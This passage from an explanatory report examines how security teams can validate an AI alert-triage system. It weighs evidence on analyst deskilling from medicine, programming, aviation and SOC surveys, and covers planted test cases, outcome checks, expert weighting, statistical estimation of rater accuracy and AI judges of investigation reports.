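| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection after AI differed significantly from its detection before.

The two studies do not clearly conflict. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them for lasting effects, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial can't confirm this, because it didn't measure how the doctors performed without AI during the period when they were using it.

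The two studies also measured different outcomes. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so doctors could have become worse at finding very small ones without affecting the Norwegian results. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a modest loss, since the 95% interval for the change among experienced doctors runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3.

The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. On average, 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

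Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. Sánchez (2026) reviews AI in diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

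The Polish arrangement is more relevant to a validation team. An analyst who works with the AI all week and reviews a few cases blind on Friday is in much the same position as a Polish doctor on a day without AI. If the analyst's effort has dropped, the blind review will suffer, even if a month away from the AI would restore that effort.

### Programming and mathematics

The best-controlled experiments outside medicine mostly test whether people learn less with AI, not whether experts lose skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, 52 software engineers learned a new programming library, and those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who didn't. According to *Brainrot*, the AI group was weaker at reading code and finding faults in it, the skills closest to an analyst's.

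A larger trial in the same review, by Contractor and Reyes, found the opposite. Its 211 participants did better on an unaided test if they had studied with AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. In both experiments, the result seems to depend on how people used the AI. Those who asked it to explain things tended to learn, while those who had it do the work tended not to. But the participants chose how to use it, so the more motivated ones may have asked better questions.

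*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower improvement, but this was not true of those on the rosters of elite competitions. The study was observational, so weaker programmers may already have been more likely to rely on AI.

Reduced effort shows up within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On three more problems, people who had used the AI did worse than the control group and gave up more easily. Lost skill can't explain this, because people don't forget fractions in one sitting. However, the control group had just had more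 practice.

In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people verified claims with an AI over several weeks, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined over that time. Another experiment in the paper detected no loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after access to AI. Predictions based on people's scores with AI overestimated how well they did without it, so a SOC can't use an analyst's record on AI-assisted cases as evidence that the analyst is fit to check the AI.

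### Aviation

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises research on pilots, who have worked with automation for decades. In simulator tests by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots who relied on automation kept their hand control fairly well but lost more of the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Among 126 randomly selected pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a difficult manual approach better than total flying experience did.

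None of these studies randomly assigned pilots to years of automated or manual flying. Pilots who fly by hand more often may do so because they are good at it. Still, the finding about recent practice fits the junior analysts' strong results in Microsoft's phishing trial.

### What is known about security analysts

No published study appears to have measured SOC analysts' unaided accuracy before and after they began using AI. The evidence on skill loss in security consists of opinions.

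In September 2026, Swimlane, which sells AI and automation for SOCs, published a survey of 500 security staff at American and British organisations that use AI. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills, and 47% expected AI to make the profession harder to enter, mostly by raising the requirements for junior jobs. Others said AI had helped them learn, and 43% said they spent less time on repetitive work and more on broader responsibilities.

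Managers may not be able to detect skill loss from staff morale. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) reports that job satisfaction was almost the same among people who said AI had held back their skills (91%) and people who said it had helped (92%). Respondents' top concern about using AI more widely was excessive reliance on it.

Even so, 92% were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. This is hard to reconcile with the Microsoft trial, in which nearly half of the analysts given AI output that missed an attack also missed it. The two groups were different, but confidence alone doesn't show that reviewers can catch the AI's errors.

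The 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* rated over-reliance as the highest of the five risks they discussed, above hallucination (information the AI has made up). They feared it would lead to missed attacks. One manager said that people see the AI works, skip one review because it is easier, and then keep skipping them. An analyst expected skills to erode and asked how many people can still read a conventional map. The researchers classed this concern about skills as anticipated rather than experienced.

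Some interviewees had seen AI help people learn. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said that an AI system had made training new staff much faster, partly by generating new test questions so that nobody could memorise the answers.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that AI will destroy the training ground for future experts if it takes over all basic scanning, ticket triage and log analysis. This is plausible because juniors have traditionally learned what normal activity looks like by handling large numbers of routine alerts. But the paper's evidence of lost ability comes from fields such as medicine, where that evidence is disputed.

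### How weaker reviewers change the AI's score

The earlier example of an imperfect reviewer shows how deskilling would affect a validation. In that example, 400 of 4,000 alerts were attacks, and the AI and an independent reviewer each wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless alerts. The AI had 90% recall and the reviewer had 80%, but the AI's measured recall was only 59% when the reviewer's judgements were treated as correct.

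Suppose the reviewer's recall falls to 60% and nothing else changes. The AI and the reviewer now both recognise 400 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 216 attacks, and both still flag nine harmless alerts. The reviewer labels 240 attacks and 180 harmless alerts as attacks, or 420 in total. The AI's measured recall is therefore 225/420, or 54%, which is slightly lower than before although only the reviewer has changed.

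Now suppose the weaker reviewer can see the AI's answers and copies half of them at random. The reviewer and the AI always agree on the 2,000 copied answers and agree on about 87% of the other 2,000, so overall agreement is about 94%. The reviewer labels 270 alerts as attacks by copying and 210 independently. The AI flagged all 270 of the first group and about 113 of the second, so its measured recall is about 383/480, or 80%.

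| | Original reviewer | Weaker reviewer, independent | Weaker reviewer, copies half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 89% | 87% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| AI's measured recall (true figure 90%) | 59% | 54% | 80% |
| AI's measured precision (true figure 67%) | 55% | 42% | 71% |
| Attacks the AI missed that the reviewer finds, out of 40 | 32 | 24 | 12 |

Every measure of the AI improves in the last column, but the reviewer finds only 12 of the 40 attacks the AI missed, down from 32. A manager who looked only at the scores would probably conclude the AI had improved and needed less checking.

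The 80% happens to be closer to the AI's true recall than the original 59%, but copying would also inflate the measured recall of a bad AI. If the AI caught only half of the attacks, its measured recall would be 34% with the original reviewer and 64% with the weaker reviewer who copied half of the AI's answers.

A clean sample also becomes weaker evidence as reviewers recognise fewer of the missed attacks. The earlier upper bound of about 1% from 300 clean closures rises to about 1.25% if the reviewer recognises 80% of missed attacks, and to about 3.3% if the reviewer recognises only 12 in 40 (30%). In 10,000 closures, that would mean up to 125 missed attacks in the first case and up to about 330 in the second.

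Blind review prevents the direct copying in the last column but leaves the smaller problem in the middle column. That column could understate the problem, because a reviewer who has lost skill may also become worse at recognising harmless activity. If the weaker reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of harmless alerts instead of 5%, the AI's measured recall would fall to 39%. A reviewer who learned triage mainly by reading the AI's verdicts may also make the AI's mistakes even when the verdicts are hidden, which would raise measured recall again.

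### Why a better AI can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan use an economic model to explain why even a careful organisation might let its reviewers' skills decline. The better an automated checker works, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches alongside it, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice.

In their numerical illustration, an organisation with a less informative checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organisation with a better checker stops all routine practice and detects 99.3% while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. The researchers chose the assumptions behind these figures, and the result can reverse where a tool makes human expertise more valuable. But a SOC faces the same incentive, because unaided practice looks more like a waste of time as the AI improves. It may end up with nobody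 who can tell whether the AI is still good.

An organisation can resist this by setting a minimum skill level in advance. In the illustration, keeping enough skill to detect at least half of the errors during any failure adds nothing to costs with the less informative checkers and about 15% with the best one.

### Working cases without the AI

*AI as Teammate* describes the cure for deskilling as simple in principle, since the organisation only has to restore the practice that AI displaced. Regulators in other industries already require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan cite US rules under which a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. However, Gan and Gan found no study that isolates how much a given amount of practice protects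 later performance.

The doctors in the Polish study still did almost half of their procedures without AI. If their skill really did decline, that much unaided practice did not prevent it. If they were only trying less hard, more practice may be the wrong remedy.

Blind validation itself gives analysts practice at judging cases without AI. If six analysts share the double review of 300 cases a quarter, each judges 100 cases, which takes about 25 hours at 15 minutes per case. However, a random sample of closures contains few attacks. If 1% of closures are missed attacks, the 300 cases include about three, so the analysts practise dismissing alerts far more than recognising intruders. They also need to learn the adjudicated answers afterwards, or they will repeat their mistakes. The SOC should withhold the answers only for cases it plans to have them re-read later.

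### Scored drills

Drills can supply the attacks that routine work lacks. In a drill, analysts investigate and are scored on cases whose answers the SOC already knows. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. This supports using drills for teaching, but it doesn't show that they preserve an expert's skill through years of working with AI.

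A drill with more cases can detect a smaller decline in skill. Detecting a fall in a reviewer's recall from 80% to 60% takes about 36 known attacks, by the formula used earlier for the AI. One analyst would need several drills to see that many. Six analysts could review six each, which would be enough to detect a decline across the team but not to identify which analysts had declined.

People usually try harder when they know they are being tested, so a drill mostly measures skill. To measure effort as well, the SOC can plant a few similar cases in the review queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. If analysts catch 80% of attacks in drills but only 60% of similar ones in the queue, they probably still have the skill but put less effort into routine reviews. Part of the gap could also arise because attacks are rarer in the queue, and more training would do little about either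 cause.

A SOC also has to act before its reviewers drop below the standard it needs. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, people lose 10% of their capability each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To stay at or above the minimum until then, the organisation has to start with 1.372 times that minimum, because 1.372 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.

### Rotation and separate reviewers

Under rotation, each analyst spends some weeks working without the AI before joining the validation team. This should help most if the problem is reduced effort. Doctors in the Norwegian trial showed no significant loss once they had worked without AI for a while, which gives rotation some support. But the researchers did not test rotation as a remedy, and nobody knows how many weeks an analyst would need.

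A SOC could test fairly cheaply whether its analysts lose skill when they use AI. It would randomly divide them into two groups. One group would work without the AI for a month while the other kept using it, and then they would swap. Both groups would take the same kind of blind test at the end of each month. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials like this in colonoscopy.

A more drastic option is to use reviewers who never use the AI. They can't copy its answers or pick up its habits, and they stay in practice because they do all the work themselves. This is probably the best protection for the reference judgement, but it too is untested. It needs enough staff to run a small manual SOC alongside the automated one, which rules it out for most organisations. The reviewers would also need the same briefings as everyone else on new software and policy changes, or their disagreements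 with the AI would partly reflect old information.

For most SOCs, a cheaper arrangement is to record performance with and without AI separately. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend this for hospitals, along with scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. Their letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, responds to the Polish paper of the same name. Separate records make a decline in skill visible, though they don't prevent it.

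### Training juniors

Juniors need a different remedy, because they have to learn what the AI now does for them. Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026) designed exercises for this in *Toss If Perishable*. They staged two attacks on a network of 15 virtual machines and had 25 students investigate the attacks without security tools or a playbook. The students started with a ticket, a network diagram and a list of who could access what, and had to ask for any further evidence. In the first exercise, they also had to explain each request to a researcher. At the end, they wrote a report on what had happened.

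Having to ask for evidence trains students to decide where to look, a skill that an AI summary makes unnecessary. The students liked the exercises and felt they would help their careers. But the study had no comparison group and didn't follow the students into a job, so it can't show whether they became better analysts.

The evidence is better for changing how the AI helps learners. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted AI did better than a control group in practice but worse once the AI was removed. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. A SOC could configure its AI to give juniors hints about which logs to check, and to show its verdict only after they have recorded their own. Nobody appears to have tested this with security analysts.

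### Which skills can an organisation afford to lose?

Some loss of skill is acceptable. Few SOCs, for example, would suffer if their analysts forgot how to format an incident report. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation" when a tool reliably takes over part of a job and people turn to other parts. They consider this harmful only if the organisation loses abilities it needs when the tool is absent, degraded or wrong.

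Hahn and colleagues distinguish skill with tools from reasoning. Practitioners told them that people who change jobs forget how to operate particular tools but keep the ability to approach an incident, choose what to examine and connect the evidence. If that is right, a SOC can let its analysts forget the tools and expect them to keep their reasoning skills.

However, the researchers based this distinction on conversations and did not test how long either kind of skill lasts. Evidence from other fields suggests the opposite. Pilots lost more of their thinking skills than their manual control, and Gan and Gan cite research showing that mental skills generally fade faster than physical ones. The comparison with flying is loose, because using a log search tool is also largely mental work, but it still gives a SOC good reason to test its analysts' reasoning regularly.

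Reviewers may also need tool skills that other analysts can safely lose. Suppose nobody in the SOC can still search the mailbox logs without the AI, because it has done it for them for two years. A reviewer with excellent judgement may suspect that the São Paulo login led to a hidden forwarding rule, but must ask the AI to look for it. If the AI searches the wrong mailbox, the reviewer will see no rule and agree that the alert was harmless. The validation team therefore needs at least one person who can retrieve the evidence without the AI.

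## What other standards can be used beside expert judgement?

Collecting more judgements from analysts won't reveal whether they have lost skill or make the same mistakes as the AI. A SOC can also plant cases whose answers it already knows, or wait for later events to show whether the AI or the analyst was right. It can give more weight to experts with a good record, estimate error rates from how reviewers disagree, or have a second AI check the first. Most of these methods still need expert judgement at some stage.

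### Planting cases with known answers

A known-answer case is a test case whose correct answer the team decides before anyone reviews it. The SOC puts these cases into the live queue, where the AI triages them like any other alert. Reviewers then judge them blind, and the team scores both the AI and the reviewers against the correct answer.

The *SAIBERSOC* software builds an attack from recorded network traffic, changes the addresses to fit the monitored network, and injects the attack at a time the analysts don't know. It then checks whether their report names the right attacker and victim. *SAIBERSOC* compares this to a practice at LIGO, an observatory that searches for gravitational waves, where operators inject artificial signals to check that the detectors would register a real one.

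In the experiment, 63 small groups of students each faced two injected attacks. For 31 of the groups, the researchers had removed SOC detection rules that produced alerts irrelevant to the university, 14% of the total. These groups identified the injected attacks in 29 of a possible 62 reports, while the 32 groups with the full set of rules did so in 19 of 64. Injected attacks can therefore show the effect of a fairly small change. But the students knew that at least one attack was coming, and the automatic check couldn't test whether a group that named the right addresses understood what had happened.

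An altered past incident is often more realistic than an invented one. *SIR-Bench* took alerts that had proved harmless, recreated their surroundings in a test environment, and carried out real attack actions there. To do this with the São Paulo login, a SOC could copy the accountant's trip, including the flight booking, to a test account, then have a colleague log in from another device and create a hidden forwarding rule. The case would look like a routine one that the AI had closed before, but closing it would now be wrong.

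Cisco Talos' *Introducing EvidenceForge* explains that synthetic logs look fake when software generates each entry separately, because the entries don't form a coherent series of events. Adding a suspicious line to one log is therefore not enough for a realistic test. EvidenceForge, the company's open-source tool, generates more than 20 log formats from a single set of events, but Cisco Talos acknowledges that no purely synthetic data will fool an experienced analyst every time.

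The test must also hide any label that gives the answer away. Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* describes a feature that sends simulated events through a customer's live detection system, and its example event carries the label "SIMULATION". If the triage AI can read that label, the test doesn't measure its judgement. Someone outside the review team still needs a list of the planted cases so they can stop a response before it disrupts real work.

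The team should score the AI on each planted attack as a whole, as well as on each alert. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a simulation study, distinguishes an attack alert that the AI closes from an attack left with no alert. If an intrusion raises four alerts and the AI closes three, analysts may still find the intruder through the fourth.

### What the AI and the reviewers both miss

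Planted attacks can show how often the AI and the reviewers miss the same attack, which an ordinary comparison can't. For example, a SOC could plant 40 attacks and have reviewers judge all of them blind.

| | Reviewers catch it | Reviewers miss it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI escalates | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| AI closes | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 33 | 7 | 40 |

Reviewers caught 83% of the 40 planted attacks, but only three of the eight that the AI missed. The other five got past both the reviewers and the AI. If their mistakes were independent, only one or two would have done so.

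That difference matters when the team corrects its estimates. Suppose the reviewers also found six real attacks in a sample of auto-closed alerts. A catch rate of 83% would imply that the sample contained about seven missed attacks, while a rate of three in eight would imply about 16. The lower rate is the more relevant one to measure, but eight cases are too few to estimate it precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 69%.

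Planting attacks also solves the shortage of real ones. A SOC needs about 185 attacks to detect a fall in the AI's recall from 95% to 90%, and it can plant that many in a month. However, variants of one attack provide less information than separate attacks, because an AI that fails on one variant may well fail on the others. The 794 cases in *SIR-Bench*, for example, come from 129 incident patterns.

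The main weakness is that the SOC can plant only attacks that somebody has thought of, which may be easier to recognise than real ones. Whoever designs the cases can also unintentionally make them too favourable. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* acknowledges that its simulated data favours the kind of detection system it tests, and treats its good results as best cases.

### The example of airport screening

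Airports have planted test cases with known answers in real screening work for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect a prohibited item and immediately learns whether the threat was artificial. If it was, they examine the bag again without the added image.

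The largest study of this method's accuracy is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed about 1.2 million projected images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat image to 2.9% of bags.

Buser and colleagues first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance. When the average detection rate was below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images across the whole study.

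The formula for predicting reliability from the number of images, known as Spearman–Brown, fitted the data well:

new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the current reliability and *k* is the factor by which the number of images increases. Doubling the images from 100 to 200 would raise reliability from 0.7 to 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82.

An analyst who received one planted attack a week would need about two years to see 100, so a SOC can use planted attacks to measure the AI or the whole review team much sooner than it can rank individual analysts.

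Airports can also check results on projected images against covert tests, in which people carry real prohibited items through security. Across 1,184 covert tests, screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing. However, screeners detected a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items. A SOC should likewise expect recall on planted attacks to overstate recall on real ones.

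The projected images became less useful for telling screeners apart as detection rates passed 90%, because most screeners scored near the top. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

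Some projected threats also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, report visible flaws in about one image in six, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They tested 83 professional screeners on 600 images and found that poor alignment made threats easier to detect. The overall effect was small, as the share of projected threats missed would have risen from 11.7% to about 12.8% without these flaws. The flaws were much more common among loose items in a tray (45%) than in bags (7%), so the choice of background matters. A SOC can similarly reduce the problem by planting attacks among accounts with plenty of ordinary activity.

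The airport's system had no planted harmless bags, so it couldn't measure false alarms. A SOC should plant harmless cases as well, or an AI that escalates everything will get a perfect score. Planted cases don't replace random samples of real work. Screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they know it contains no projected threat, and an analyst could make the same mistake with an alert.

### Waiting for outcomes

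Later events sometimes settle whether the AI's recommendation was right. For example, a customer may find stolen data for sale, or a forensic examination may find malware on a machine whose alert the AI closed. This is stronger evidence than an analyst's opinion because it doesn't depend on how suspicious the alert looked at the time.

Evidence that an AI's recommendation was mistaken can take a long time to arrive. *SAIBERSOC* cites a 2018 Verizon report in which organisations took several weeks to years to detect an attack. By then, the vendor may have replaced the version of the AI that made the mistake.

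Outcomes are also subject to verification bias, because investigators look much harder at alerts that the AI escalates. Suppose 100 attacks raise alerts, and the AI escalates 80 and closes 20. Investigators confirm 76 of the 80, but only 5 of the other 20 are ever discovered. The SOC's records show 81 attacks, of which the AI caught 76, so its recall appears to be 94% instead of 80%. If the AI had escalated only 60 of the attacks, its recall would still appear to be 85% at the same discovery rates.

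A confirmed breach can prove that an alert was wrongly closed, but having no confirmed breach doesn't prove that closures were correct. The best use of a breach is to find every earlier alert connected with the intruder, record what the AI and any reviewers decided, and add the alerts to the frozen case set with the confirmed answer. Like other hand-picked cases, these alerts should not count toward the regular error rate.

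A SOC can produce some outcomes for software flaws itself by trying to exploit the flaws on a copy of its systems. In *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation*, Holm and Rodhe (2020) attempted exploits against 1,179 machines on an isolated practice network and used the results to train a model to predict whether an exploit would work. The model was right 98.2% of the time in cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its training.

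A working exploit refutes an AI's claim that attackers can't use a flaw. A failed attempt is weaker evidence for the claim, because someone else's exploit might work. Neither result shows whether attackers will try to use the flaw, so exploit testing can check only part of how an AI ranks flaws for patching.

Containment is the hardest recommendation to check by its outcome. If the SOC isolates a machine, forensic investigators may be able to determine whether an intruder was on it. They can't observe what the intruder would have done if the machine had stayed connected, so the outcome doesn't show whether the isolation was worth the disruption.

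### Giving more weight to better experts

Some questions, such as how much damage an attack would have done, have no outcome to check answers against. A panel with adjudication can correct one analyst's mistake, but it gives a careless member the same vote as a careful one. Roger Cooke's Classical Model instead weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers.

The experts give a low, a middle and a high estimate for each quantity. They should believe that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low estimate, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. Some questions are about what the organisation wants to know, such as how many of this quarter's 400 critical flaws attackers will exploit within 90 days. Others are calibration questions, to which the organiser knows the answers but the experts don't, such as how many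 of the 400 critical flaws from the same quarter two years ago attackers exploited within 90 days.

Cooke's method then calculates two scores from the calibration questions. The first is statistical accuracy. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Suppose an overconfident analyst has five in each band, so that half of the true answers fall outside the ranges. The analyst's score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance, which is about 1 in 7,000.

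The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by answering "between 0 and 400" to every question. The method multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight and can exclude experts whose accuracy is too low.

Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the method were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined a later and larger collection of 49 studies with 530 experts. They weighted the experts by their performance on about 80% of the calibration questions in each study and tested the weights on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Cooke invented the method being tested, but the data are public.

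The advantage of weighting experts by performance came from narrower ranges. Equally weighted panels scored slightly better on statistical accuracy, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Much of the benefit also comes from asking experts for ranges at all. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but their middle estimates averaged 533. Combining their full ranges gave a middle estimate close to 200, whether or not the researchers weighted the experts by performance. Across all the studies, a plain average of middle estimates was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the best performance-weighted combination.

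*Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* applies the method to cybersecurity, using experts to estimate how often attackers would succeed in running their own code on a target machine in 24 scenarios. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, warn that the method is fairly demanding. A SOC would have trouble justifying it for individual alerts, but it could suit an annual review of the probabilities and costs behind patching priorities. The calibration questions must call for the same kind of judgement as the real ones, since an analyst who is good at estimating phishing rates may know little about software flaws.

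### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statistical methods can estimate how accurate each reviewer is even when nobody knows the right answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979, for combining doctors' assessments of patients. It works because each case has only one right answer, so accurate reviewers tend to agree with each other more often than careless reviewers agree with anyone.

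Suppose an AI and two analysts, A and B, independently judge 1,250 alerts. The double review described earlier produces exactly this kind of data.

| AI | Analyst A | Analyst B | Alerts | Final estimated chance of an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | Attack | Attack | 109 | 99% |
| Attack | Attack | Harmless | 81 | 89% |
| Attack | Harmless | Attack | 36 | 75% |
| Harmless | Attack | Attack | 21 | 57% |
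| Attack | Harmless | Harmless | 99 | 18% |
| Harmless | Attack | Harmless | 89 | 9% |
| Harmless | Harmless | Attack | 84 | 4% |
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | 731 | 0.3% |

The calculation starts with a majority vote, which gives 109 + 81 + 36 + 21 = 247 attacks. The AI flagged 226 of them, so its provisional recall is 226/247, or 91%. Analyst A's is 85% and analyst B's is 67%. The same method gives provisional false-alarm rates.

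It then uses these rates to calculate how likely the alerts in each row are to be attacks. For the 21 alerts that only the two analysts flagged, it multiplies the provisional base rate by the chance that the AI would miss an attack and both analysts would catch it. Comparing the result with the corresponding figure for a harmless alert gives a 64% chance of an attack, so each of the 21 alerts now counts as 0.64 of an attack instead of a whole one.

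With these new weights, the method recalculates the recall and false-alarm rate of the AI and both analysts, then the chances for each row, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. They settle at a recall of 90% for the AI, 80% for analyst A and 60% for analyst B, with false-alarm rates of 10% for all three and a base rate of 20%. The counts come from an invented SOC with exactly these rates, so the method has recovered the true values. It also estimates that two of the 731 alerts that everyone dismissed were attacks, though it can't identify them.

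In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a method that needs only two raters but requires two groups of cases with different base rates. In the earlier example, where an AI and a reviewer judged 4,000 alerts, the second group could be 800 alerts from a subsidiary under heavier attack, judged by the same two raters.

| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI says attack | 13.5% | 47.5% |
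| Reviewer says attack | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| Both say attack | 7.425% | 36.125% |

These six figures are enough to find six unknowns: the base rate in each group (*b*₁ and *b*₂), the AI's recall and false-alarm rate (*R* and *F*), and the reviewer's (*r* and *f*).

We calculate how much more often both raters say "attack" than they would by chance. This excess is 0.07425 − 0.135 × 0.125 = 0.0574 in the first group and 0.1594 in the second. If the raters' mistakes are independent, it equals *b*(1 − *b*)(*R* − *F*)(*r* − *f*) in each group.

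Next, we compare the groups. The AI's rate of "attack" answers rises by 0.34 and the reviewer's by 0.30. If their error rates are the same in both groups, only the base rate can explain this, so

(*b*₂ − *b*₁)(*R* − *F*) = 0.34 and (*b*₂ − *b*₁)(*r* − *f*) = 0.30

Multiplying these gives (*b*₂ − *b*₁)²(*R* − *F*)(*r* − *f*) = 0.102. Dividing each group's excess by 0.102 removes the error rates and leaves

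*b*₁(1 − *b*₁) / (*b*₂ − *b*₁)² = 0.5625 and *b*₂(1 − *b*₂) / (*b*₂ − *b*₁)² = 1.5625

The solution is *b*₁ = 10% and *b*₂ = 50%. (Base rates of 90% and 50% also fit, but only if both raters are worse than chance.) Therefore *R* − *F* = 0.34/0.40 = 0.85, which gives the AI a false-alarm rate of 0.135 − 0.10 × 0.85 = 5% and a recall of 90%. The same steps give the reviewer a false-alarm rate of 5% and a recall of 80%. Treating the reviewer as correct gave the AI a recall of only 59% on the first group, far below the corrected 90%.

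### When the raters share mistakes

Both methods assume that raters make mistakes independently of each other within each group of alerts, real attacks and false alarms. This assumption fails if a reviewer has seen the AI's answer.

Suppose analyst A now copies a random half of the AI's answers and judges the other half as before. Analyst B still works independently. Dawid and Skene's method gives the following results.

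| | True figure | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's recall | 90% | 96% |
| AI's false-alarm rate | 10% | 4% |
| Analyst A's recall | 85% | 90% |
| Analyst B's recall | 60% | 50% |
| Base rate | 20% | 24% |

The calculation treats the copied answers as two independent confirmations. This makes the AI and analyst A look better than they are, and the only independent analyst look worse. The estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly, so testing how well the model fits the data would not reveal the error.

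Hui and Walter's method fails in the same way. In that example, if the reviewer copies half of the AI's answers, the method estimates the AI's recall at 95% instead of 90%. The error is larger for a worse AI. If the AI caught only half of the attacks, the method would estimate its recall at about 70%.

Hiding the AI's answer prevents copying, but the raters can still make the same mistakes if they follow the same playbook or lack the same log. More elaborate models include this overlap as another unknown. The two-group example already has six unknowns and only six observed figures, so estimating the overlap requires more data. Planted attacks can provide it because they show directly how often the AI and the reviewer miss the same attack.

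The assumption of equal error rates in both groups may not hold if a SOC uses phishing emails as one group and cloud alerts as the other, because the AI may be better at one than the other. Using the same kind of alert from two business units is safer. These methods also need a reasonable number of attacks in the sample, because with only a handful, a few chance agreements can change the estimates considerably.

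### Using a second AI as judge

A second AI could review far more cases than analysts can. The most relevant test is *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026), in which Panasonic researchers had language models grade SOC investigation reports. The researchers drew up a checklist from 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. It covers, for example, whether the report gives evidence for each observation and whether anyone looked at earlier alerts.

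Their system grades each checklist item from 1 to 5 in three stages. One model gives a quick score. Another breaks the item into specific checks for that report, such as whether the timing of unusual traffic matches the maintenance work that supposedly caused it. The last stage combines the quick score and the checks into a final score and written feedback.

Okada and colleagues compared the system's scores with those of human experts on 755 checklist items from 50 reports. The rank correlation was between 0.58 and 0.66 for five of the six language models they tried, and 0.38 for the sixth. A correlation of 1 would mean the system and the experts put the items in the same order. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

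Correlation doesn't show whether a judge is too generous. With one model, a simple prompt had a correlation of 0.65, almost the same as the full system's 0.66. But the simple prompt tended to give high marks, and its typical error was 1.24 points, compared with 0.89 for the full system. A SOC that wants to set a pass mark should check the size of the errors as well as the correlation.

The researchers also tested the system on 44 reports in which they had planted defects, such as a missing explanation for a conclusion. It clearly identified 29 of the defects, partly identified nine and missed six. The simple prompt clearly identified 16. The system is a cheap and quick way to find badly argued reports. It costs about four cents and takes about three minutes per report, while managers' feedback took more than 30 minutes on average.

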